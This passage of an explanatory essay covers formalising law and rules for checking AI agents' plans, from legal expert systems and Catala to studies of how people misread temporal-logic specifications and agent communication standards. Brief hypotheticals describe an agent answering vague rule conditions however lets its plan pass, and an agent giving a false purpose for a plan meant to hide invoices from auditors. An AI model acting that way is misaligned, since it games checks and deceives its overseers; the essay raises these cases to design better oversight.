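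The word "not" caused a subtler problem. The program treats a statement as false if every attempt to prove it fails, which is called negation as failure. This works well for most exceptions, because if nobody can show that an exception applies to Peter, it is reasonable to assume that it doesn't.

Abandoned babies are different because the act counts a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as born there to a qualifying parent unless someone shows the contrary. If nobody knew who the parents were, the program would fail to prove that the baby has a qualifying parent, conclude that the baby has none and refuse citizenship, which is the opposite of what the act requires. Sergot and colleagues solved this by making "has no qualifying parent" a separate fact, which somebody must establish by identifying both parents and showing that neither qualifies. Their analysis also exposed a gap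 in the act. If the parents turn up later and neither qualifies, the logic withdraws the child's citizenship, but the act does not provide for this.

Rules for AI agents need the same distinction. If a checker applying the airline's cancellation rule took "hasn't flown" to mean "nothing shows that the passenger has flown", it would approve a cancellation even if the agent had never looked up whether the passenger had flown.

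The act also lets the Secretary of State treat a twelve-month limit as six years in special circumstances. Sergot and colleagues wrote one rule for the normal limit and another for the longer one, which applies only if the Secretary of State has decided to use it. The program doesn't predict or judge that decision. This is a sensible way to handle discretion, and a plan language could copy it by making a named person's approval a condition of an action.

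Some provisions depend on what would have happened, such as whether a person would have become a citizen if they had not died. The restricted logic could not express this directly, so the team wrote a second set of rules for people who had died. They found this extremely tedious, but thought the main difficulty was working out what the drafters had meant. They could express most of the act in the language, though they often had to add extra rules.

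### No vehicles in the park

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart thought that every legal rule had a settled core and a surrounding area of doubt, a feature he called "open texture", and that deduction could not decide the doubtful cases. Bench-Capon and Visser, in *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems*, define a concept as open-textured if the law leaves courts to decide case by case when it applies.

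His critic Lon Fuller questioned whether even the core was settled. Suppose veterans want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, but the ban is meant to keep the park quiet and safe, and keeping this truck out would not obviously do either. A program that contained only the rule and the fact that trucks are vehicles would forbid the memorial.

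The Nationality Act contains open-textured terms, such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". Sergot and colleagues let the program assume that these terms apply and attach them to its answer as conditions. For example, it might report that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, notes that this avoids having to build vague concepts into the formal rules.

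Bench-Capon and Visser point out that this leaves the user to resolve all the open texture. A program of this kind treats both "aged over 65" and "had a good reason for claiming late" as yes-or-no questions. Two officials could answer the second differently for the same person and get opposite results, both logically correct. If an AI agent answers such questions about its own plan, the formal rule constrains it very little, because it can give whatever answer lets the plan pass.

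Other designs let a program leave some cases undecided. One set of rules gives conditions under which a concept definitely applies, another gives conditions under which it definitely doesn't, and the program gives no answer when neither set is met. For the park, the rules could count cars as vehicles, exclude prams and leave electric scooters undecided. A plan checker could use the same method and refer undecided cases to a person. This wouldn't help with Fuller's truck, which the program would put in the wrong group rather than leave undecided.

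*The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (Leith, 2010) defends a more fundamental objection, which Leith first published in 1986. He argues that law has no fixed core of meaning for a program to capture, because it develops through conflict in which each side presents its own version of the facts and, if enough money is at stake, its own interpretation of the law. He mocks the idea that two litigants could each show a judge a printout from an expert system and claim to have won. Leith and a colleague also interviewed barristers, who valued knowledge of procedure more than knowledge of the rules. One said that nearly every case depends on the judge.

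Sergot and colleagues stressed that they wanted only to apply rules to individual cases, which they considered much easier than simulating legal reasoning, and they had never promised to replace judges. *The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving* (1990) extended this reply, arguing that a system with one fixed interpretation can help with the routine administration of complicated laws, while a system with several conflicting interpretations is better for advising citizens and testing proposed legislation.

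This reply answers much of Leith's objection. Barristers mostly see cases that people are willing to fight over, whereas a benefits office handles many that nobody disputes. But a fixed interpretation is still somebody's choice, and a citizen needs a way to challenge it. Companies have an easier task when they write rules for their own agents, because they can decide what counts as a large payment. A rule that an agent must obey the law would still bring back the open texture, because companies can't decide what counts as negligence or discrimination.

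Leith also complained that hardly anyone used these systems. One program, meant to guide magistrates through sentencing, never got beyond demonstrations. He thinks its designer misjudged what magistrates needed, since they had little reason to want a machine that told them what to do. Merigoux and colleagues, who are far more sympathetic to formal methods, agree that logic programming never became widely used in the organisations that run large legal computer systems. They cite the difficulty of translating law and the social gap between lawyers and programmers.

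### Code beside the statute

The programming language Catala addresses both problems. Merigoux and colleagues limit it to laws that amount to calculations, such as those on taxes, benefits and pensions, where officials don't normally have to use judgement.

Even these laws have a structure that ordinary programming languages handle badly. Section 121 of the US tax code lets people who sell their main home exclude some of the profit from their taxable income. It begins with the general rule that the seller must have owned and lived in the home for at least two of the previous five years. Later paragraphs limit the exclusion to $250,000, raise the limit to $500,000 for some married couples, and cancel the exclusion if the seller has already used it within the past two years, so a reader who stops early can get the wrong answer. Programmers usually put the special cases first and the general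 rule last, so their code no longer follows the order of the law.

Catala lets them keep the law's order, because it treats a general rule as a default that later exceptions can override. In simplified notation, part of the section looks like this:

```
limit = $250,000

exception to limit:
  if   the couple files a joint return
  and  the couple meets the ownership and residence conditions
  and  neither has used the exclusion in the past two years
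  then limit = $500,000
```

A couple with a profit of $400,000 would owe tax on $150,000 of it under the general rule, but on none of it under the exception. If two exceptions apply at once and the law doesn't rank them, the program reports a conflict and shows where each exception comes from.

Each piece of code sits beside the paragraph of law it translates, and a lawyer and a programmer write it together. In the French administration that Merigoux and colleagues studied, lawyers instead wrote a long specification in ordinary French, and programmers worked from it, often without ever looking at the statute. The specification was frequently ambiguous, so programmers spent hours on the phone asking the lawyers what it meant.

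To test the language, Merigoux and colleagues translated the whole calculation of French family benefits, which is spread over 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. They compared their program's results with those of the official online simulator and found no discrepancies. The simulator didn't cover children in the care of social services, so they also read its public source code and found a mistake. Wealthier families normally get reduced benefits or none, but in France's overseas territories the income cap doesn't apply to families with one child. The code omitted this exception, and the simulator's maintainers corrected the mistake.

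The mistake was in a tool that estimates what people are entitled to, so it isn't evidence that anyone received the wrong payment. Working through every article was still valuable, because it uncovered an error that comparing results had missed. The formal language may be only part of the reason, since two people who read the statute and the source code equally carefully might have found the error too.

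Merigoux and colleagues also produced a machine-checked proof that the most delicate step in turning Catala into ordinary code preserves its meaning. This rules out one source of error, but if the lawyer and the programmer misread the statute, the program will reproduce their mistake.

The work is slow. In four two-hour sessions, lawyers and programmers completed about 15 per cent of section 121, including its most important exceptions. Merigoux and colleagues concluded that a small team could translate the entire US tax code in a few years. That seems optimistic because the estimate rests on part of one section, although a lawyer had picked that section as one of the hardest.

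### When several people encode the same law

If two competent people translate the same statute and get different results, at least one of them has made a choice that the text didn't force. Australian researchers tested how often this happens with the country's Copyright Act 1968. In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants who had already worked together on encoding projects independently translated four exceptions to copyright. These exceptions allow people to use protected works for research, criticism, parody and news reporting. On average, their rules were 4.27 per cent alike.

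In the second week, the three coders spent two hours agreeing on names for the key terms and then independently translated three other provisions. The average similarity rose to 57.64 per cent. The meeting may not explain the whole increase, because the provisions were different. Three people are also a very small sample.

The first figure also overstates the disagreement, because it depends heavily on wording. The act requires an author to be a "qualified person". One coder might name this condition Author_Was_Qualified_Person and another Qualified_Person_Author. A program treats these names as unrelated, although a human reader can see that they mean the same thing. Agreeing on names removes such differences. But even after the meeting, the coders interpreted some provisions differently, and the researchers concluded that people with legal expertise had to review the results as well.

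*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) describes a follow-up experiment with two groups of four people and a stricter method. Coders first name the basic statements according to five sentence patterns, such as subject, verb and object. They then identify what the law requires, permits or forbids, arrange everything into if-then rules, and translate these into a logic that allows exceptions. Comparison with the earlier experiment suggests that agreement improved significantly.

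One of the paper's examples shows that a consistent method can still produce a doubtful reading. The act defines copyright as a set of exclusive rights "unless the contrary intention appears". Drafters normally use this phrase to mean that a definition does not apply where the act clearly uses the word in another sense, but the paper encodes it as a rule that a work has no copyright if a contrary intention appears. If all eight coders had followed this example, their encodings would have matched but probably been wrong.

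The translator also has to add a lot in this example. The word "exclusive" becomes two rules, one permitting the owner to copy the work and one forbidding everyone else to do so. Another rule permits copying for research, which contradicts the prohibition. Until someone specifies that the research exception takes priority, the logic reaches no conclusion about whether a student may photocopy a chapter for research.

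These experiments have a practical lesson for systems, such as the agricultural robots, in which a second AI agent independently writes a specification. Running both formal versions on the same cases and looking for different verdicts, as Merigoux and colleagues did with the French simulator, is more useful than comparing their text, which would mostly reveal differences in naming. This method depends on someone choosing the right cases.

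### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed in a different way. Its computers did what their designers intended, but the rule they applied was not the law.

From 2015 the government compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with annual income figures from the tax office. Payments depended on earnings in each fortnight, but unless people produced records showing otherwise, the system divided their annual income evenly over the year and treated the average as their actual earnings.

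Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, lost her job, and then lived on benefits with no other income. The system would divide her $26,000 in earnings by 26 and treat her as having earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those when she was out of work. It would then demand that she repay benefits she had been fully entitled to. A checker would have verified the division, which is correct, but the law required her actual earnings for each fortnight, not an average.

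The government raised hundreds of thousands of false debts this way, and a class action ended in a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars. In July 2023, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that averaging was not consistent with the law, but that officials still put the proposal to ministers without making clear that it needed new legislation. People also had to disprove debts that could be several years old, often without payslips from former employers.

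Placing code beside the statute might have exposed the problem, because a programmer would have found no paragraph authorising averaging to put that code beside. But the failure was institutional, since officials had already received a warning in plain English, and a warning from a program would not necessarily have stopped them either. The commission recommended giving independent experts access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, so that people outside the department can check them against the law.

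A company could make the same mistake by giving an AI debt-collection agent a formal rule based on averaging. Every plan could then pass the check even though the resulting demands for money were all unlawful. The people who receive the demands would need a way to see the rule and challenge it, since nothing in the record of checked plans would look wrong.

### What governments still use

Governments have run laws as computer programs for decades, though rarely in a form that outsiders can read. Merigoux and a different group of colleagues reconstructed the program that calculated French income tax. It dated from 1990 and consisted of 80,000 lines in a language the tax authority had invented, plus 6,000 lines of hand-written additions. Only a handful of experts could follow it. The French military had more trouble with its payroll, which involves 174 bonuses and supplements. After three attempts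 to replace the software, the government had to scrap the new system, which had made mistakes such as paying a soldier's family three cents.

These programs show that a state can depend on formalised law for a long time and still struggle to maintain it. Every amendment requires somebody who understands both the statute and the code. The Nationality Act program never had to be kept up to date, because its developers built it as an experiment and then moved on to other laws.

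The Rules as Code movement tries to make encoded laws easier to maintain by having governments publish official machine-readable rules, ideally written at the same time as the legal text. New Zealand's government tried this in 2018 with teams of policy staff, legislative drafters and programmers. Australian researchers have encoded parts of the country's traffic rules, its building code and its law on old criminal convictions. It is unconfirmed how many of these encoded laws officials still use in 2026, or whether any government relies on Catala for actual payments.

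Since July 2018, Danish ministries have had to consider whether officials could administer a new law digitally, which encourages them to write simple rules with clear, consistent terms. This avoids some of the translation problem by changing the law itself, much as Caterpillar restricted its writers so that machines could translate their manuals. However, a law that is easy to automate may be less fair in unusual cases. A fixed age or income limit is simpler to compute than "special circumstances", but it gives officials no room to help someone who narrowly misses it.

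Companies can follow Denmark's example more easily than most governments can, because they don't need a parliament's approval to rewrite their refund policies. A shop that wants an AI agent to handle refunds can replace "a reasonable time" with "30 days" and send exceptions to staff.

Language models could take over much of the tedious work of translating laws into code and updating the code after each amendment. In 2021 Merigoux and colleagues wrote that attempts to automate the translation had so far been unsuccessful. Models have improved a lot since then, but the accuracy of the newest ones in translating whole statutes is unconfirmed. The mistakes in Soteria's model-drafted rules suggest that people would still have to check the translations carefully.

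Good tests would help, but lawyers have to write them, and in France tight budgets limited the number and quality of the tests. Software can generate some tests. *CUTECat* (2024) applies concolic execution to Catala programs. It runs a program on one example, notes which conditions decided the result, and works out new examples that would make the program take a different path. This can exercise exceptions that a lawyer forgot to test, but it can't produce a test for an exception that the translator left out of the program, such as the one for single-child families overseas.

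## How well people understand formal statements

Before a checker can enforce a rule, someone has to judge whether the rule captures what people want. Many researchers assume that people can do this with formal rules because every symbol has an exact meaning. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic rules as interpretable by people. Three cited relevant social science research, but none had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

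### Capture the flag

Siu and colleagues then tested 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each person saw 30 maps of a simple grid game, each with rules for the blue team's robots. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red robots, which never moved. Participants had to say whether every route that obeyed the rules would win, whether some route that obeyed them would lose, or whether no route could obey them.

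The rules were in signal temporal logic (STL), which attaches a time window to each condition. A simple set, made up here for illustration, might be:

```
G[0,30]  distance_to_red > 1
F[0,30]  at_flag
```

G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment", in this case between steps 0 and 30. A robot that obeys both rules keeps its distance from red and reaches the flag in time. But the rules don't require it to bring the flag home, so they don't guarantee a win.

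On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45 per cent. Half of the rule sets in the experiment guaranteed a win, so someone who approved every one without reading it would have scored about 50 per cent.

Participants read some rules as formulas, some in indented English and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but the format didn't significantly affect their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main problem. Longer or more deeply nested rules weren't significantly harder either, although even the longest had only 49 symbols.

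Participants were biased towards approval. They were usually right when the rules guaranteed a win, but usually wrong when the rules allowed a loss. Both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning route and stopped once they found it. With the two rules above, they would picture a robot fetching the flag and carrying it home, and approve.

People who were familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher. They were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. So a company couldn't use its experts' confidence to decide which of their approvals to recheck.

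Siu and colleagues don't claim that the 45 per cent would apply to real robots. The participants were all new to the task, and even experts in formal methods rarely check rules by hand. People who work with a real system would have some idea how often its rules are faulty. They would also have more to lose than the participants, who earned 67 cents for each correct answer.

### Making people show their work

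The same laboratory tried to improve the results by making people explore the rules before answering. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) gave 55 adults ten rule sets each and offered only two answers, valid or invalid. Two groups had to draw three winning routes before they could approve a rule set, or one losing route before they could reject it. Software told one of these groups whether its routes obeyed the rules, and the other got no feedback. A control group didn't have to draw anything.

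The group with feedback got 67 per cent right, the group without it 66 per cent and the control group 62 per cent, differences that could easily be due to chance. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent. The overall score of 65 per cent was better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but Hurley and colleagues consider it unacceptable for most practical uses. They excluded eight people who had given up on the task, which may have inflated the score.

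The routes help to explain the mistakes. When a rule set was faulty, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with routes that obeyed the rules. The participants who gave these wrong answers could follow the rules, but three winning routes don't show that every route the rules allow will win.

Participants' accuracy didn't differ significantly between valid and faulty rules, so the bias towards approval didn't clearly reappear. It's hard to tell why, because the new experiment used longer rules and fewer possible answers.

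One participant had a better method and imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If it couldn't get caught, the participant only had to check whether it would reach its goal in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who are used to looking for cases that satisfy a rule but defeat its purpose.

### Common misreadings

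People also misread individual formulas. Two of the researchers behind Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began their project after a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing temporal logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They went on to test students on an applied logic course and researchers who already knew the language. These are the shares of wrong answers:

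| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English into formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The last group had only 11 students, but its results closely match those of the 57 students a year earlier. In all three groups, writing a formula was much harder than reading one.

In standard temporal logic, "x until y" is true only if y eventually happens. Half of the students in 2021 and nine of the 11 in 2022 overlooked this when they translated formulas into English.

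The airline rule "not cancel until confirm" contains the same trap. Suppose an agent looks up a booking, sees that it is too old to cancel and tells the customer so. The agent never cancels anything, but its plan breaks the rule because it never confirms whether the passenger has flown. To allow this harmless plan, the rule would have to be "either never cancel, or not cancel until confirm".

When people wrote formulas, their most common mistake was to leave out "always". For example, without "always" in front, the rule "if the agent makes a payment, it records the payment in the next step" applies only to the first step of the plan. An agent could look up an account first, pay second and never record the payment, and the plan would still pass.

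Some students also assumed that anything a formula didn't mention would stay the same, which is the mistake behind the frame problem. Replacing symbols with English words sometimes created new confusion. The students' software used "after" to mean "in the next state", but some students read it in its everyday sense. The course later changed the keyword to "next_state", which seemed to help.

Earlier studies found similar problems with Z, a formal language for describing software. In *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot tested 120 people who knew Z and had training in logic. In one question, a rule stated that if a reactor's coolant was above its maximum temperature, the status report would not be "OK". Participants were told that the report was not "OK" and asked what followed about the temperature. Nothing follows, because something other than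 hot coolant could have caused that report. In the hardest versions of this type of question, up to 45 per cent of participants drew the invalid conclusion.

More experienced users of Z made fewer mistakes. In the experiment on if-then rules, people scored 90 per cent with realistic wording and 79 per cent with abstract wording, but in the other experiments they often did better with abstract wording. Vinter and colleagues also found that many people made the same mistakes. In a pilot study, every participant mistranslated one simple formula in the same way. A second reviewer offers little protection against a mistake that both reviewers would make.

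*Formal Specification Comprehension* (Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, 2014) reports the most favourable results for Z. The study tested 25 students near the end of a course on the language, and 89 per cent of their answers about its symbols were correct. Accuracy was 83 per cent for a single if-then statement, but fell to 66 per cent when one if-then statement contained another. It was lowest, at 63 per cent, for operations that didn't cover every situation. Soteria's checker looks for gaps of this kind, so software can largely make up for this weakness.

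### Programmers as reviewers

Programmers can misjudge a formal statement even when it looks like ordinary code. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a postcondition written by a language model. The programmers recognised 74 per cent of the correct postconditions but only 49 per cent of the faulty ones, no better than chance. They were about equally confident in both cases, and more experienced programmers were no more accurate.

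One function returned the items that two lists have in common, each listed once. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct result is [1], but the faulty postcondition required [1, 1]. Only 10 per cent of the programmers who saw it noticed the error, while 92 per cent of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

Suppose a model drafts 100 such conditions for a company, ten of them faulty, and the company's reviewers perform like these programmers. They would approve about five of the faulty conditions and reject about 23 of the 90 good ones. Most of their objections would be mistaken, so the company might start to ignore the reviewers.

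All the faulty postconditions in this study rejected at least one correct result. In a plan checker, a fault like that would block good plans, and users would probably complain. Rules that are too weak, like those that let the robot lose, are more dangerous because nobody notices them until something goes wrong. The programmers had some sense of this weakness, but their ratings of how complete the postconditions were had a correlation of only 0.18 with how many bugs the postconditions could catch.

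Comments in English didn't improve accuracy overall. The programmers were less accurate when a comment left out part of the condition than when it matched exactly, but incomplete comments made them more confident than no comment. A reader may likewise rely on an agent's explanation of its own formal plan and miss what the explanation omits.

Two other recent studies give more reason to think explanations help. In *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026), 25 people, mostly software developers, read requirements that a program had derived from regulations. After reading plain-language explanations, they rated the requirements as clearer, and the rate at which they identified concerns rose from 40 to 59 per cent. They judged the same requirements both times, so some of the improvement may have come from a second reading. They also became much more confident, but the programmers' results suggest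 that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

In *Viverra* (2026), online workers answered questions about a program faster and more accurately when its code included notes that a checker had already proved true. Each question was about a fact in one of the notes, so the result shows that people can use a true formal statement. The study didn't test whether they would notice a false one.

### Simplified English in the workshop

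Controlled languages designed for human readers have a better but inconsistent record. *Simplified English for aircraft workcards* (1996) tested 175 working aircraft technicians on workcards, which tell them how to do a job. Those who read cards in Simplified English understood them significantly better. The benefit was greatest for difficult cards and for non-native English speakers.

Understanding a card is only useful if the technician then does the job correctly. Drury, an industrial engineer at the University at Buffalo, reports an experiment in which people maintained a small engine and made fewer mistakes with instructions in Simplified English than with the original ones. But they made more mistakes with a hybrid of the two, so a company that only partly adopts a controlled language may do worse than one that doesn't adopt it at all.

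Other studies found little or no benefit. Stewart's *Effect of AECMA simplified English on the comprehension of aircraft maintenance procedures* tested 41 students from 21 countries, none of them native English speakers. Eckert's *The use of Simplified English to improve task comprehension* (1997) tested 148 aviation students, mechanics and instructors in Mexico. In both studies, the readers of Simplified English did a little better, but not significantly. The weaker readers in Stewart's study seemed to gain the most.

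A translation is more useful for some readers. *Language error in aviation maintenance* covers 254 maintenance staff at nine sites in Chinese-speaking countries. A Chinese translation was the only document change tested that helped significantly, making people about 10 per cent faster.

Simplification may also make text harder to understand. Wang and Friginal (2025), in *From Tradition to Innovation?*, analysed 8.2 million words of maintenance manuals for one type of airliner. They warn that simpler language can remove links between sentences that help people follow a text. They measured features of the manuals and didn't test readers, and they note that little research exists on whether the simplified language improves comprehension.

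Attempto Controlled English is closer to an AI plan language than Simplified English is, because software can translate it into logic. Kuhn tested it by showing people small diagrams and asking whether sentences about them were true. People did better with Attempto than with a more formal notation, and they learned Attempto in less time.

### One case or every case

Kuhn's readers had to compare each sentence with one situation, and a technician with a workcard has one job to do, but the capture-the-flag players had to consider every route the rules allowed. If a robot can move in four directions or stay where it is, it has 5^30 possible routes over 30 steps, or about 900 billion billion. Many of these break the rules, but a person could examine only a tiny fraction of the rest.

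Greenman and colleagues also asked people whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers and found much higher accuracy than in their own experiment. Training and having two possible answers instead of three may explain part of the gap. But judging a single sequence is also much easier, because a reader can go through it one step at a time, as a checker does.

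A single losing route is enough to show that a set of rules is faulty, but somebody has to think of it. Someone who understands every word of a rule may still approve it because they haven't thought of the bad case. In Meijer's file example, a user asked to approve "foo.txt and bar.txt are gone afterwards" would probably agree. If the software also showed a folder from which notes.txt had disappeared, which the rule allows, the user would object at once.

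Software could search for such cases. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people routes that barely satisfy the rules, since these are more likely to reveal a gap between the rules and what people want. Siu and colleagues also propose letting people choose between several versions of a rule, which might reduce their bias towards approving whatever they see.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a system for people who know what they want but can't write temporal logic. It shows them sequences of events, and they mark each one as acceptable or not. Every answer eliminates the formulas that are inconsistent with it. If each answer removed half of the remaining formulas, 20 answers would narrow a million down to one. The method depends on people judging each sequence correctly and on the right formula being among the candidates.

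People also find it hard to describe their own wishes in full. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) found that rules inferred from people's demonstrations of how they wanted objects arranged had an advantage over rules that people specified themselves in a formal language. When people described their wishes in ordinary language, they often left requirements out. Rules written in English would therefore still need to be tested on cases.

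A computer could have judged the rules in the flag game, because the researchers had defined winning exactly. They used it as a stand-in for wishes that are harder to formalise, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". For such wishes, a program can produce revealing cases, but people still have to judge those cases.

A short plan without branches is easier to review than the rules that determine which plans are allowed, because the plan covers only a single case. Whoever approves the rules must usually do so before the agent has written any of the plans that those rules will allow.

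### A proof too long to read

People can sometimes rely on a formal text without reading it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis gives the best possible bound on how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value.

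Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a version in ordinary mathematical language would run to 60,000 pages. Yet the day after the release, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, declared full confidence in the proof.

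Torres (2026) lists the four questions behind the checks in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*: whether the formal statement matches the hypothesis that mathematicians mean, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step. Only the first is about what people mean, and answering it doesn't require reading the proof.

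That question was manageable because the statement is short. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that the whole claim fits in two of the 175,187 files. The checkers also didn't have to rely on Alpöge's wording, because Mathlib already contained a formal version of the hypothesis.

Rules for AI agents are rarely as short or familiar as the Riemann hypothesis, and Soteria's developers kept finding mistakes in theirs after a careful first reading. Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, a plan also depends on a model of the world, and someone has to judge whether that model is right about things like files, bookings and people.

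Torres points out that the checks show that the proof is correct but don't explain it. This is a serious loss for mathematicians, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas from the proof will take years. A company that wants to know whether an agent's plan can leak customer data has less need to understand the proof, as long as it understands the rule and the world model.

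## Whether a stated plan reveals what a system intends

Someone who understands a plan, the rules and the world model can work out what an agent is about to do, but not necessarily why. Suppose an agent proposes to move a company's old invoices to another server and delete the originals. It might do this because the other server is cheaper, or because the company's auditors can't search it. The plan is the same in both cases, so a checker will return the same result.

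If the agent submits this plan with the explanation "to save money", it makes one claim about its steps and another about its purpose. Nobody has to trust the agent about the steps if the checked plan is the program that runs, as in SPA. A plan that only guides the agent, as in Soteria, is more like a forecast and needs a monitor to check that the agent follows it.

The explanation has no such backing. A plan language could include a field for the purpose, and a checker could catch some false entries. If the stated purpose is to save money but the world model shows that the other server costs more, the agent is either mistaken or misleading. The checker could also remove each step in turn and test whether the rest would still save money. This would expose an unnecessary step, such as emailing the invoices to an outside address. But the original plan passes both tests even if the agent's real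 aim is to hide the invoices.

### Messages defined by beliefs

In the 1990s, researchers who wanted programs from different makers to work together tried to build statements of belief and intention into a formal language. A US defence research programme produced the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML). Labrou and Finin (1998) explain in *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language* that each KQML message has a label expressing the sender's attitude to its content. The same content, such as "the door is open", can be an assertion, a question or a request.

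The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, went on to give such labels exact meanings. In its *Communicative Act Library Specification*, FIPA (2002) defined 22 types of message by what the sender believes and intends. The definition of "inform" is:

```
<i, inform(j, φ)>
  FP: B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i(Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)
  RE: B_j φ
```

Here i is the sender, j is the receiver, φ is the statement and ¬ means "not". B_i φ means i believes φ. Bif_j φ means j believes either φ or its opposite, and Uif_j φ means j is unsure but leans one way. The FP line gives the conditions for sending the message, and RE is the effect the sender wants. The sender must believe the statement, must not think the receiver already has a view on it, and wants the receiver to believe it. An airline's booking agent that informs a refund agent that a passenger hasn't flown complies only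 if it believes this itself.

FIPA treated promises in much the same way. An agent that agrees to deliver a box is formally informing the other agent that it intends to deliver it. The logic resembles one that Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque published in 1990. An agent has a persistent goal if it keeps pursuing the goal until it believes it has succeeded or that success is impossible. An intention is a persistent goal that leads the agent to act. Agreeing therefore reports the sender's state of mind at the time. If the agent decides an hour later that delivery is impossible, it can drop the intention and never deliver the box, and its original message was still correct when sent.

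The scheme also assumes that agents are sincere. Under FIPA's rules, an agent that receives a message may conclude that the sender met the conditions for sending it. FIPA acknowledged in a footnote that an agent might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information. It left those cases out of the standard, but a rule meant to guard against dangerous AI has to cover them.

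### What an outsider can check

In *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, Wooldridge (1999) asked how to tell whether a program complied with a communication standard such as FIPA's. Checking that a message has the right form is trivial, but checking its meaning requires showing that the program believes what it sends, in the sense of belief that FIPA uses. Nobody knew how to attribute beliefs of that kind to a program.

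A programmer could add a list called "beliefs" to the code, but most programs have no such list, and the name doesn't prove that the list affects what the program does. FIPA didn't require one. It allowed a program's goals and intentions to be implicit in the workings of ordinary Java or database software, so claims of compliance were hard to disprove. Some developers ignored the official meanings, and *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) names three agent programming languages that don't use them.

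Wooldridge proposed replacing belief with a definition of knowledge from the theory of distributed computing. Under this definition, a program knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation the system could be in, given the program's current point in its code and the contents of its memory. Suppose a booking program sets a marker to 1 only after the airline's database has shown no flown flights. Whenever the marker is 1, the database must have shown no flown flights when the program checked, so the program knows that it did. Anyone with the code can prove this without deciding whether programs have minds.

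This makes honesty about facts checkable in principle, but only by someone who can see inside the sender. Applying it to a large language model would be extremely hard because the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers instead of one marker. Even a successful proof would establish only what the program knows, not what it is trying to achieve.

Wooldridge's language, which he offered only as a proof of concept, also had two kinds of message that KQML and FIPA lacked. With "commit", an agent guarantees it will do something before a given condition becomes true. With "refrain", it guarantees it won't do something while a given condition holds. An agent could promise to refrain from cancelling a booking while the passenger's flight record is unconfirmed, which is nearly the airline rule that Soteria checks. Both kinds of message are about actions, so a checker can compare them with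 a plan.

### Public commitments

The computer scientist Munindar Singh instead defined messages by the commitments they create between agents, because nobody can reliably determine the beliefs and intentions of agents built by different people. He expressed those commitments in temporal logic. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) illustrates the idea with a football match. If the referee calls a foul, it is a foul, whereas the same word from a player changes nothing. Similarly, a successful bidder at an auction owes the money even if they never meant to pay.

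Suppose a selling agent offers a part for $5 to any buyer who accepts by Friday, with delivery within three days. In simplified notation, the offer creates this commitment:

```
G (accepted_by_Friday ⇒ F[0, 3 days] delivered_at_$5)
```

As in the flag game, G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment" within the stated time. If a buyer accepts on Thursday and the seller then charges $6, the messages and the invoice prove the breach, and nobody has to establish whether the seller intended to charge $5. Without the time limit, the seller could always claim that it would deliver tomorrow, and no record could prove otherwise.

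Public rules can replace some demands for sincerity. For example, a marketplace could require a seller to quote every buyer the same price on the same day. This would catch one kind of dishonesty without anyone examining the seller's beliefs.

Commitments protect less well against irreversible harm, because a record can prove a breach only after it has happened. That is enough when a buyer can get a refund for an overpriced part, but not when an agent has permanently deleted files it promised to keep. Before an agent takes an irreversible action, someone has to check its plan against the commitment.

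### From formal meanings to hidden plans

Neither language became the common standard its designers had hoped for. KQML split into dialects. FIPA's standards never won the commercial support its founders expected, and the Swiss organisation behind them dissolved in 2005.

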